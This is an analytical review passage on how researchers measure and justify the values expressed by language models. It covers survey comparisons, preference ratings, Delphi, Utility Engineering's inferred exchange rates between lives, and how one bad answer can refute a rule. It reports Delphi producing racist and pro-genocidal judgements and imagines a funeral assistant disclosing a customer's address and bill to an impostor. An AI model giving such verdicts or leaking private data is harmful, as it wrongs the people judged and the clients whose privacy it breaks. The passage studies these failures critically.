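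They rotated the human map to fit the model's as closely as possible and correlated the coordinates, which gave scores from 0.04 to 0.37. They also compared the distances between pairs of statements, which gave scores from −0.04 to 0.18. In both comparisons, a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Comparing how values relate to each other in a model and in people can strengthen or weaken the claim that the model resembles them. If people who rank obedience high tend to rank independence low, a model that resembles them should show the same trade-off, and its average scores can't show whether it does. A model can also be consistent without showing the human pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time, but its map fitted the human one poorly (0.07 at temperature zero). GPT-5.1 varied much more between runs and had the best fit.

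The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the human map reflects disagreement between 35 people, whereas a model's map reflects variation between repeated runs of one system. Small accidents in writing out a list of 140 items may cause much of that variation, and they need not resemble differences in moral outlook. A model that gives the same ranking every time has no map, even if its ranking matches one of the human viewpoints exactly. Two of the Qwen models had no map for this reason, and Zheng and colleagues rightly report their scores as undefined instead of low.

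In a simpler comparison, the researchers correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint closest to it. The correlations were again weak, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33, so the poor match doesn't depend entirely on the maps. But when the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at the higher setting. The weak match with people may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the model.

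*GYROval* (2026) notes a similar limit in an earlier study by Rozen and colleagues, which compared the structure of six models' questionnaire answers with that of answers from 53,472 people. The models' answers showed the human structure only under a specific prompting strategy, so the resemblance depends on the prompt as well as the model.

What a match between a model's answers and people's answers shows depends partly on the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. Some prompts mention the user's country, some ask the model to answer as a person from that country, and others ask it to forecast what people there would say. Mentioning a country often changed the answers considerably, but did not always bring them closer to those of people in that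 country. Even an accurate forecast would be a weak sign of shared values. A pollster who correctly predicts that most Egyptians will call religion important knows something about Egyptians, but her own view may be quite different.

### Questionnaires and real situations

Even if a model matched a population's questionnaire scores perfectly, those scores might still be a poor guide to what the people prioritize when they make decisions.

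*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares the values people prioritize in a questionnaire with those they prioritize in specific situations. Its dataset, Re³Culture, draws on more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. They also picked situations they considered realistic and important in their culture, ranked the values that should guide a response, and wrote that response. A language model converted the ranked values into Schwartz's ten so that the two sets of priorities were comparable.

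The researchers tested whether a person's questionnaire ranked pairs of values in the same order as the person did when answering a specific question. If someone ranked security above tradition when answering a question about an elderly parent, for instance, they checked whether her questionnaire did too. The order matched about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A person's own questionnaire did better than those of people with quite different values, so it contained some information, but very little for predicting a particular decision.

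No single ranking of conformity and self-direction could fit participants' answers on both social issues and personal choices. In questions about law, rights and social justice, they gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, they gave much more weight to self-direction (0.361 against 0.115).

The 53 per cent result may somewhat understate the true connection, because the language model that converted the values will have made some mistakes and the questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values. Both add noise, which pushes the result towards 50 per cent. Still, a developer who tuned a model until it reproduced Japanese questionnaire scores would have little reason to expect it to set the same priorities as Japanese people when a user asked for advice.

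Matching people's conclusions may not be enough either. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared mainly about whether information was accurate and verifiable, while the one from China cared more about social harm and public order. A model that agreed with both of them on this question could disagree with one of them about a true report that might cause unrest.

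"Answers as people do" could also mean matching what people personally value or what they think their community expects. Yao and colleagues asked people for both, and the two profiles were similar but not the same. When models simulated members of a community, their profiles were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values. They were also closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people. A developer might want either kind of match. An assistant that helps a newcomer avoid giving offence at a wedding should know what the community expects, but a model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce their own answers.

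### What preference ratings record

Preference ratings, which stand in for values in most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, are weak evidence of what people value.

In a separate analysis, Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another. They used conversations from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of many countries and backgrounds. They selected those in which participants had been guided to discuss values or controversial subjects, where values should be most likely to decide which answer people prefer. They then used a language model to extract every reason from the participants' written feedback.

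| Reason in the feedback | Share of feedback |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

Someone who gave several reasons is counted in several rows. The researchers also measured how much the preferred and rejected answers differed in the values they expressed. If people were choosing by values, they should mention values more often when the difference is larger. The share mentioning values rose from 5.7 per cent in the quarter of pairs with the most similar values to 15.5 per cent in the next quarter, but then fell to 13.9 per cent in the third and 10.4 per cent in the fourth.

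The 11.4 per cent figure is the share of feedback that explicitly gives agreement with values as a reason. Values could have influenced a larger share of the preferences, since a participant might call an answer helpful partly because it took her side, or leave out a reason she thought was obvious. The language model may also have misclassified some of the feedback.

Even so, the result undermines the common inference that people share the values expressed in the answers they prefer. Suppose a woman asks how to tell her parents that she is leaving their church. One answer respects her decision but gets a fact about the church wrong, and the other is accurate but urges her to stay. If she chooses the second for its accuracy, a program that learns from her choice may treat it as a preference for tradition. Over thousands of ratings, random errors of this kind would tend to cancel out, but not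 if, for example, the answers that favoured tradition were also consistently better written.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing answers that differ in values but are equally accurate, helpful and fluent, although such pairs are difficult to write. Yao and colleagues prefer to ask people directly which values guided their own responses. A language-model judge rated the responses as fitting the participants' ranked values in 95.3 per cent of its judgements, and still did so in 84.5 per cent when the researchers swapped the top two values. This suggests that the judge's ratings depended mostly on which values people had selected, and not much on their order.

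### Is "alignment" just a word for similarity?

A researcher could accept all these limits and still defend "aligned" as merely a technical term for similarity. Researchers often give ordinary words a narrow meaning, as statisticians do when they call a result "significant" without claiming that it matters. Cognitive scientists already call two systems aligned when their outputs are similar. The researcher can also fairly say that if a paper prints the formula for its alignment score, a reader who takes the score as praise has not read the definition.

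Using "aligned with" to mean "similar to" is harmless when the paper names the comparison group and does not imply approval. A simple check is to substitute "similar to" and see whether the argument still works. "The model is more similar to Swedes than to Bulgarians" keeps its meaning, but "The model is dissimilar to Bulgarians, so its developers should correct it" lacks a reason why the difference should be corrected.

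Santurkar and colleagues come close to meeting both conditions. They name every group, explain their use of "alignment" in a separate passage, and call their dataset a probe, warning developers against optimising for it indiscriminately. But one sentence in their introduction mixes the two senses by contrasting training "intended to make models more human-aligned" with the greater "misalignment" they measured afterwards. Replacing "aligned" with "similar" removes most of the apparent paradox, because training on what raters like can make a model less like people.

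The condition about approval is harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues named their comparison group but did not meet this condition, because they called movement towards the group's average a shift towards "human norms". Yao and colleagues define cultural value alignment as an ability to respond in line with the judgements of a "target" community, so matching that community counts as an achievement. This is unobjectionable for a developer who has already decided to serve that community. Yao and colleagues also justify this choice on the grounds that appropriate behaviour in social situations depends partly on shared expectations. Whether shared expectations deserve that authority is a moral question, and they can't answer it with data on what people value.

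Wightman and colleagues name their groups with unusual care and distinguish similarity from the alignment that comes from training on preferences. In their discussion, however, they worry that models are closer to people of higher social and economic standing, because widespread use might reinforce the values of the already privileged. They imply that a general-purpose tool should not favour those people's values. Many readers will agree, but it does not follow that a model should be equally similar to everyone.

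Some of the survey questions concern gender equality and gay rights, and most of the models either refuse to answer these or support equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that respondents with traditional or conservative views may account for the gap with religious respondents. If so, developers could narrow the part of the gap that comes from these questions by making models less supportive of equal rights, which many people who worry about privilege would oppose.

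Zheng and colleagues give the clearest disclaimer, writing in their ethics statement that their work does not define a "correct" morality and that readers should not treat the scores as claims of moral superiority. Yet in their introduction they justify the measurement partly by pointing to AI systems that behave unexpectedly because what they have learned differs from the norms their developers intended. Thirty-five people's rankings do not record what any developer intended, so a model could match them closely and still behave unexpectedly for that reason. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether differences in structure predict differences in behaviour.

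## What could justify saying that a model's expressed values are the right ones?

Suppose a company runs an assistant that helps bereaved families plan funerals. A researcher gives the model 500 realistic requests and establishes, with the checks that an expression claim needs, that its advice gives a lot of weight to family customs. She wants to say that the model is aligned. Her full argument would be:

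1. When families ask about funerals, the model gives a lot of weight to their customs.
2. A model that helps families plan funerals should give a lot of weight to their customs.
3. The model is therefore aligned in this respect.

The conclusion follows only from the two premises together, and more testing can support only the first. Whether the second, the bridging premise, is true does not depend on the model's existence.

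"Weight" must have the same meaning in both premises. If the second premise is about following customs, a count of how often the model mentions them is the wrong measure. The conclusion also covers only customs, so a model that is aligned on them may still recommend needlessly expensive coffins.

Someone who wants to defend the second premise could try at least five kinds of support:

| Basis | What the researcher would claim |
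|---|---|
| The values of the people affected | Mourners want their customs to count |
| A fair procedure | People with different views settled on this principle under fair conditions |
| The norms of a role | Funeral directors are expected to follow a family's customs, and the assistant does part of their job |
| A published specification | The company has told the public that its assistant will respect customs |
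| A minimal moral floor | Almost any morality requires respect for the dead and the bereaved |

These can conflict. Suppose a man dies after living with his male partner for twenty years, and his parents ask for a service that, by their custom, only blood relatives attend. An assistant that gives weight to the family's customs will help them leave out his partner.

### The values of the people affected

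People who will be affected by a system's advice have a claim to help choose its values. A developer that lets them do so doesn't have to settle which moral theory is true, and is less likely to substitute its own staff's values for everyone else's.

But a majority can be prejudiced. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) points out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views, which doesn't make discrimination against Roma right. Similarly, most families who use the funeral service might approve of leaving the partner out.

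A defender can reply that only considered values should count, not those that rest on prejudice, ignorance or pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar approaches, in which some economists disregard choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, and other theorists "launder" preferences to correct for bias. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a distortion, and the preferences themselves don't determine that. The reply is good, but it changes the premise from what people value to what they value after certain corrections, and the researcher has to list and defend those corrections.

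She would also need evidence from the people affected, including some who never use the assistant, such as the partner. The premise concerns what the assistant should do, so "How important is tradition to you?" is the wrong question to ask them. A devout woman may put tradition first in her own life and still want an assistant that serves everyone to mention the alternatives.

### Delphi and its critics

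The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, in October 2021. Visitors to its website typed in a situation and received a short judgement. For example, Delphi labelled helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a revised version of the original Delphi paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training Delphi on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements by paid online workers. They started with a language model of 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on common-sense questions. Many of the judgements appear in several versions, because the researchers turned statements into questions, added context and reversed some of the rules. On examples it had not seen, Delphi gave the same judgement as the workers 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent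 for OpenAI's GPT-3.

Visitors soon found answers that few people would defend. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi's output was that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was acceptable but spending $15 billion was wasteful, and visitors could easily get it to produce racist, sexist or pro-genocidal statements. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

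Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi was an inconsistent normative model, not, as the original paper claimed, "the first unified model of descriptive ethics". They accept that a large collection of moral judgements could help describe what a population thinks. But Delphi gives a verdict on any situation, including those that nobody in the data had judged, and a verdict is a claim about how things ought to be. Because Delphi learns from what most workers said, it also treats the average view as correct.

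They call this a category error and illustrate it with Francis Galton's 1907 account of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check, but a moral question has no comparable answer to check the average against.

Jiang and colleagues say the answer depends on whether moral truths exist independently of what people believe, an unsettled philosophical question on which they take no side. If such truths exist, averaging many judgements might approach them, much as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If they don't, the average could still be a first approximation to a morality that people have built together.

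The comparison with marbles is weaker than it looks, even if moral truths exist. Suppose that t is the correct answer to a moral question, b is a bias that everyone shares, and each person i also makes an individual error eᵢ. The average of n judgements is

average = t + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

If the individual errors are independent and as often too high as too low, the last term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but b stays the same size. Averaging a million judgements from people who share a prejudice therefore does not reduce that prejudice. Jiang and colleagues concede that a model built this way will pick up its workers' shared prejudices, which they call a crucial limitation.

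Delphi's developers defend it mainly by comparing it to the World Values Survey, whose staff report people's views without being taken to endorse them. They argue that Delphi's answers can be read the same way. Claiming that people should abide by those answers "requires additional arguments", which they say they do not provide. They also oppose using Delphi as a moral authority.

This is a concession that a bridging premise is needed. But the comparison with the survey only partly works, because a survey reports what share of people gave each answer. Jiang and colleagues themselves call "People think abandoning babies is bad" descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" prescriptive, and Delphi's answers have the second form.

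A person can read such an answer as a prediction of what most workers would say, but a program that uses Delphi can't. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences while another model wrote stories, and other researchers used it to steer software agents towards social norms in text-based games. In both cases the prediction determines what happens next, so whoever installs Delphi is assuming that the system should follow these workers' judgements. There may be good reasons to follow them in a children's story, but the developer has to give those reasons.

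In a later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) also overstate their case when they write that providing ethical judgements is normative "regardless of context". An interpreter who translates a witness's words as "stealing is wrong" isn't prescribing anything, and neither is an actor who says the same line on stage. It is safer to say that an output is normative when people or programs use it as a verdict.

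The two sides also disagree about conflicting judgements. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral framework derived from judgements that contradict one another will be self-contradictory. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake, and they are right that the starting points of moral reasoning need not be consistent. Moral philosophers often start with conflicting intuitions and work out which to give up. But Delphi's training includes no such step, as its builders acknowledge. Delphi judged genocide okay "if it creates jobs", and drumming okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30.

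The journal version of the Delphi paper makes a narrower claim than the revised preprint, which said that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and says that most of these workers were educated and white. It gives 92.8 per cent as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the workers' labels. Some of the older wording remains. The sentence reporting that figure also refers to other language models' "correct predictions", and the next describes those models' moral sense as limited.

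### Descriptions and verdicts in the labels

A label can describe something or judge it, and the same person may answer differently depending on which is asked for. Suppose a school bans "distracting" clothes. A teacher may say that a skirt in a photograph is short but that the pupil wearing it hasn't broken the rule, because the skirt is part of a costume for the school play. If a developer uses answers about skirt length to train a system to detect violations, the system will flag pupils whom the teacher would have excused.

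Creating Delphi's training data involved a similar step. One of the sources is a collection of social-media posts that people had labelled for offensiveness and sexual content, among other things. For about 28,000 examples, the researchers turned these labels into judgements, so that posting something offensive or lewd became "bad". That will often be fair, but a person who labels a joke between spouses as lewd hasn't said it was wrong to make it.

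Talat and colleagues list other judgements that aren't clearly moral. Delphi output "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but harms nobody else, and "you shouldn't" for a Mormon drinking coffee, which seems to reflect a religious rule. Even "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require. In the journal paper, Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection by citing psychology research which argues that moral norms and social conventions can't be coherently separated. That argument supports including judgements about rudeness, but not judgements about allergies.

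A researcher who uses labels to support a bridging premise should have asked people for the judgement that the premise needs. She can check existing labels by giving the same items to two similar groups, asking one to describe each item and the other to judge, with the rule in front of them, whether each item breaks it. If the second group finds fewer violations than the first group's descriptions imply, the descriptive labels are too harsh to be used as verdicts.

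### A fair procedure

People who disagree about values may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure, as the losing side accepts an election. A fair procedure is therefore an attractive way to choose values for a system with many kinds of users. The researcher has to show that people chose a value, such as respect for custom, through a process that gave each of them a fair say, but not that the value is correct.

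The Delphi researchers took their approach from a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. Many people judge many cases, and a theorist looks for patterns in their judgements, states them as general principles and applies these to new cases. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls added that ethics has to "work from both ends". People should sometimes revise a principle that conflicts with a firm judgement about a case, and sometimes give up a common judgement that conflicts with a principle of justice. Philosophers call the resulting agreement between principles and judgements reflective equilibrium.

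Talat and colleagues doubt that a model can be the final result of any procedure of this kind. They regard ethics as a continuing debate in which people have a right to contest what others have decided, and point to the abolition of slavery as a change that began with dissent. A model that has learned past judgements gives people no way to object, and they call the approach "populism without democracy".

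A defender could answer that this objection applies only to freezing the result, since a developer can repeat the procedure, publish the principles and let people appeal against them. That answer works for procedures that include such steps, but not for Delphi, whose workers never heard one another's reasons. Edelman and colleagues explain why reasons matter. If one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another ranks them the other way round, a record of preferences shows only a difference in taste. If the first group says that free speech helps people find the truth, and the second that abuse drives some people out of the discussion, each can respond to the other's reason, and they may find a rule that both can accept.

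In the journal paper, Jiang and colleagues tried to combine the two ends of Rawls's method, judgements of particular cases and general rules, in a program called Delphi-Hybrid. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the program writes paraphrases and breaks the sentence into parts. Delphi judges each part, rating shooting a bear as negative and saving your child as positive. The program also draws judgements from ten rules in the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, including one against killing. It then marks which judgements contradict each other and searches for a set that breaks as few logical constraints as possible. It concludes that shooting the bear to save your child is morally neutral.

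This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it doesn't establish that the outcome is right. The program can find which judgements fit together, but its designers chose the ten rules and decided how to apply them. The program would also accept a consistent set of bad judgements.

A researcher who relies on a procedure would therefore have to report who took part, how she chose them, what they knew and whether they could answer each other. She would also have to show what happened to minority views and whether participants had agreed to this use of the result. Even a perfect procedure supports only the second premise, so she would still have to test whether the model follows the agreed principle.

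### The norms of a role

Professions have worked out standards for dealing with people who depend on them. A funeral director listens to the family, keeps confidences and doesn't press a religion on anyone. If an assistant takes over part of that job, it is reasonable to hold it to the same standards, because grieving clients need the same protection whoever advises them. Differences between professions' standards also explain why one model may need to behave differently in two jobs. For example, it should argue for a view when coaching a debater that it should not argue for when acting as a doctor.

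To use this premise, a researcher has to establish what the norm is. Dönmez and Falenska cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a norm rests on two kinds of expectation. People expect others in the role to behave in a certain way, and they believe others think they should behave that way. They comply partly because they expect approval if they do and disapproval if they don't. A survey of funeral directors' personal values would miss both expectations, so the researcher should ask directors and clients what most directors do, and what other people would say about a director who did otherwise. She also needs evidence of how the model advises families, not only its questionnaire scores.

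Established norms can be bad. Jiang and colleagues mention that smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world. Some funeral directors might, by long custom, take instructions only from blood relatives, and a model that copied them would fail the dead man's partner. The best defense of relying on norms is to appeal to the purpose of the role. If directors follow the family's wishes to care for the bereaved, that purpose is a reason to ask about the partner, who is bereaved too. This defense relies on care for the bereaved as well as on the norm, so the researcher should state both.

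A second difficulty is that an assistant isn't a member of a profession and has no licence that could be revoked. Talat and colleagues stress that we hold people, but not machines, accountable for what they do. The company that runs the assistant can still be held to account, and families can complain to it or sue. A quite new role, such as chatbot companion, may have no settled norm to appeal to, in which case the premise needs another basis.

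### A developer's published specification

Some developers publish the principles their models should follow. Edelman and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles in training. Such a document gives a researcher a standard she didn't invent. It also has some moral force, because users rely on what a company tells them. If the funeral company has promised to respect customs and its model doesn't, the company has broken its word, whether or not the promise was wise.

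But a company can keep its word and still do harm. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that serves its operator's aim of engagement by keeping people scrolling, but leaves many of them worse off. The funeral assistant could follow a specification to favour the most profitable package just as easily as one to respect customs.

Publishing a specification opens it to criticism, which is more than most papers on values do. This supports a limited claim that the model conforms to its specification. To call the model aligned without qualification, a researcher would also have to defend the content of the specification, using one of the other bases.

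Conformity can also be hard to establish. Edelman and colleagues object that principles in ordinary language leave the model to interpret them. They warn of moderation systems that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, since a rule against slurs doesn't specify who may use them. "Respect the family's customs" leaves unclear whether a partner counts as family. A researcher should therefore state which version of the document she used, quote the clause she tested, and check whether independent readers agree on what it requires in each case. She should also include cases where two clauses conflict, because an easy case may not show which clause the model prioritizes.

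### A minimal moral floor

Some requirements are basic enough to defend to nearly anyone. Dönmez and Falenska note that several traditions describe a minimal morality, centred on fairness, trust, cooperation and avoiding harm, which different groups interpret and rank in different ways. A developer who relies on this minimal morality needs much less agreement than one who claims to have found the complete set of right values, and these basic requirements cover the errors that matter most.

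But agreement tends to disappear when the floor is specific enough to test. The parents in the funeral example favour fairness, and they think it is fair for relatives to decide. No floor has unanimous support either. Jiang and colleagues, who used the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one, note that its ban on slavery excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. They defend the choice by saying that nobody can represent every viewpoint at once. A better defence is that a slaveholder's dissent is no reason to think slavery might be acceptable.

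Their test shows how a floor can work in practice. They wrote 38 templates based on the declaration and filled them in with 213 identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They stated their assumption that all of these people should have all of these rights, so readers can see why they count any disagreement by the model as evidence of bias.

Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements, or about 105. The rate was highest for groups defined by socioeconomic status, at 6.07 per cent, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent.

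Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned people's hopes for a fairer world as well as facts about the current one. But the first wording is ambiguous. "Homeless people have the right to own property" may be a moral claim or a description of how a society treats them, and a model could reject the description without rejecting the right. Only the second wording clearly expresses the researchers' stated premise, so 0.2 per cent is the better measure of how often Delphi fell below their minimum standard.

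A low figure shows that a model rarely denies basic rights when asked about them in a single sentence. It doesn't show that a funeral assistant would think to mention the partner, or that the model's other priorities are good ones. Passing a floor test rules out some serious faults, but a researcher who wants to claim more needs a premise that sets a higher standard.

### Can facts and values be separated at all?

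The argument at the start of this section has one factual and one normative premise. A critic might call this division artificial, because measuring a value already involves evaluation.

This view has good grounds. Edelman and colleagues point out that nobody can ask a person about every possible choice, so anyone who wants to learn her values has to select a few. To find out whether she values integrity, a researcher might ask if she would tell a painful truth or honor a promise that is hard to keep. But only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask these questions. In addition, many of the words researchers use both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call such concepts "thick". For example, calling a reply "cruel" describes its content and also condemns it.

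Rebecca Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, argues that instruments help to create what they measure and that even writing a prompt is an evaluative act. In one example, Google's model LaMDA gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". This is good evidence that wording affects the result, but weaker evidence that measurement involves evaluation. An instrument can change what it measures without any evaluation, as when a cold thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea.

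The objection does mean that a researcher can't present a value profile as free of value judgements, because she chose which values to look for, which situations to use and what counts as expressing a value. She should give reasons for those choices. Where she uses a thick concept, she may not be able to separate description from evaluation neatly. If the model's reply to the partner really was cruel, it was bad in at least one way, and adding "models should not be cruel" as a separate premise looks pedantic. The dispute will then be about whether "cruel" was the right word, which a program's label won't settle.

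For most value profiles, though, the second premise remains separate. The thesis compares world maps. The Mercator projection preserves angles but stretches areas near the poles, while other projections make different compromises, and all of them can be accurate by accepted rules. A mapmaker chooses a projection to suit her purpose, but her choice doesn't determine where a captain ought to sail. Similarly, a researcher who includes tradition in her questionnaire has judged that tradition is worth asking about, not that a model should score 5 on it. A colleague who wants a score of 2 could use the same questionnaire.

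If anything, the objection makes it more important to state the premise. When evaluation enters at several points, readers will want to know which judgements affected the measurement and which supported the verdict, since they may accept the first and reject the second. A richer theory of values doesn't supply the premise either. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would distinguish lasting values from passing tastes, and compare them to a grammar. A grammar limits what counts as a sentence but doesn't determine what anyone says, and their models would likewise leave open which values a community should endorse.

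### Descriptive and normative benchmarks

Johnson's thesis distinguishes normative benchmarks, which evaluate a system by what it ought to be, from descriptive ones, which report what it is and which values it expresses in use. She prefers descriptive benchmarks because people hold many different values, and a benchmark that prescribes one set may entrench a narrow culture and push other views aside. Where possible, she wants evaluators to report distributions of answers instead of single verdicts. One of her examples of what gets lost is the "win rate" that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. That figure reduced many people's differing preferences to one number.

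One of her results shows the advantage of describing a model's answers before judging them. On a survey question about whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and farthest from those from the Netherlands. Readers in Moscow and Amsterdam can agree on this. If the answers were hostile, someone who believes that a general-purpose assistant should treat gay people as equals has a reason to call them a fault. That reason does not depend on how Dutch respondents answered. If they had been the most hostile in the survey, it would still apply to a model that resembled them.

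Some people, however, need a verdict on a model's values as well as a description of them. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know more than that its answers resemble those from Vietnam. Normative benchmarks are also not objectionable in themselves. The human-rights test of Delphi was one, and its assumption was explicit, so a critic could accept the count of disagreements while disputing whether each one was a fault.

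A benchmark can change from descriptive to normative without any change in its questions. Suppose a benchmark measures how far a model's answers are from those of survey respondents, and a developer trains its next model to reduce that distance. The developer has made the respondents its standard and now needs to justify that choice, which wasn't necessary when the benchmark was only descriptive.

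## When do bad answers show that a model is misaligned?

Suppose the company that runs the funeral assistant adopts a rule that the assistant must never give one family's details to another, because grieving clients need to be able to trust the company. A tester posing as a cousin asks about another customer, and the assistant gives out the customer's address and bill. That one conversation shows that the assistant doesn't meet the standard. If the assistant had refused, the tester would have learned much less, because it might still share the details with the next caller, or in response to the same request in Portuguese.

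This asymmetry arises because a rule such as "The assistant never does this" covers every situation the assistant could face, so one counterexample refutes it and no finite number of good answers can prove it. Good answers can only help a tester estimate an upper limit on how often violations are likely to happen. If a model breaks a rule with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but a rate just below that would still mean nearly 1,000 violations in a million conversations. The calculation assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the tester, but someone who badly wants an address may try harder than the tester did.

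The asymmetry doesn't apply to every standard. If the company requires the assistant to answer at least 99 per cent of questions about prices correctly, one wrong answer doesn't show that the assistant has failed. A large sample can give good evidence of whether it meets the standard.

### What one bad answer leaves open

The tester has to verify the violation, since the assistant may have made up the address. Programs that search for violations also make mistakes, which matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one of every 10,000 answers, and a program wrongly flags one in every 1,000 good answers. In 100,000 answers, the program will flag at most 10 real violations and about 100 false ones, so a person has to check the flagged answers.

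The answer must also be something that the rule forbids. Suppose the tester asks, "If you had to give a client's address to a journalist or a debt collector, which would you choose?" and allows only those two replies. Neither reply discloses an address, so neither breaks a rule against disclosure, though the assistant's choice may be a reason to test it further.

One verified violation doesn't show how a model behaves in general. An assistant that gave out a person's address might do so in half of all such conversations or in one in a million, and it might give excellent advice on other subjects. It did break the privacy rule, but calling it "misaligned" suggests something much broader. The rule also needs a justification, because breaking a bad rule isn't a fault.

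### How forced choices become utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They concluded that coherent value systems have emerged in language models, and they called some of the values "shocking" and undesirable. Their best-known result is that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers didn't observe such a trade. They inferred the ratio in several steps:

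1. They wrote short descriptions of outcomes. The main set has 500, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property".
2. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.
3. They repeated the question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected the pairs that were likely to be most informative.
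4. They fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome to others.
5. They checked whether the fitted utilities matched the model's choices on other pairs.

The fitting uses a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

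where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

The choices were quite orderly, especially in larger models. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent. This supports an expression claim, namely that a ranking describes the choices well.

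To get exchange rates, the researchers described outcomes as quantities, such as a number of lives saved in a country, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives in each that have equal utility. If they have the same a, the ratio is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. So a ratio of ten requires d to be 2.3 times a.

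An exchange rate of ten to one can reflect a strong preference or a slight one. Suppose each variance is again 0.5. If a is 1, then d is 2.3, and a model offered equal numbers of Japanese and American lives would choose the Japanese lives 99 per cent of the time. If a is only 0.1, because the numbers have little effect on the model's choices, then d is 0.23 and it would choose the Japanese lives only 59 per cent of the time. Both models would have the same exchange rate. These figures are invented, and GPT-4o's curves may be steep, but the example shows why readers need to see the choices as well as the ratio.

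### Does the ranking of lives break a standard?

Mazeika and colleagues list "unequal valuation of human life" among the undesirable results, which implies that a model should value people's lives equally whatever their nationality. Few readers would dispute this standard, and several of the bases for a bridging premise would support it. It is harder to show that the model violated the standard.

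When the two options save equal numbers of people, a single answer can't show that a model is misaligned, because even a model that valued everyone equally would have to pick one country. Only a pattern across many answers could be evidence of misalignment. More direct evidence would be a model repeatedly choosing to save one Japanese person over ten Americans, whichever option came first, when the options didn't differ in any other way. Even these choices would be hypothetical, and they would violate a rule about how a model ranks lives but not a rule about how it treats people.

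In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale that let it decline to choose, it answered "No preference" in every comparison. Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are largely responses to the way researchers ask, so treating them as the model's inherent biases could be a mistake.

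*Utility Engineering* anticipates part of this objection. Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, even though its choices as a whole reveal a preference. An employer can likewise say nationality makes no difference and still hire unequally. Their method also allows for indifference. If a model has no preference and always answers "A", asking the question with the options in both orders makes each outcome win half the time, so the two get equal utilities. Forcing a choice therefore doesn't create a ranking by itself, and something else must be making GPT-4o consistently favor some outcomes.

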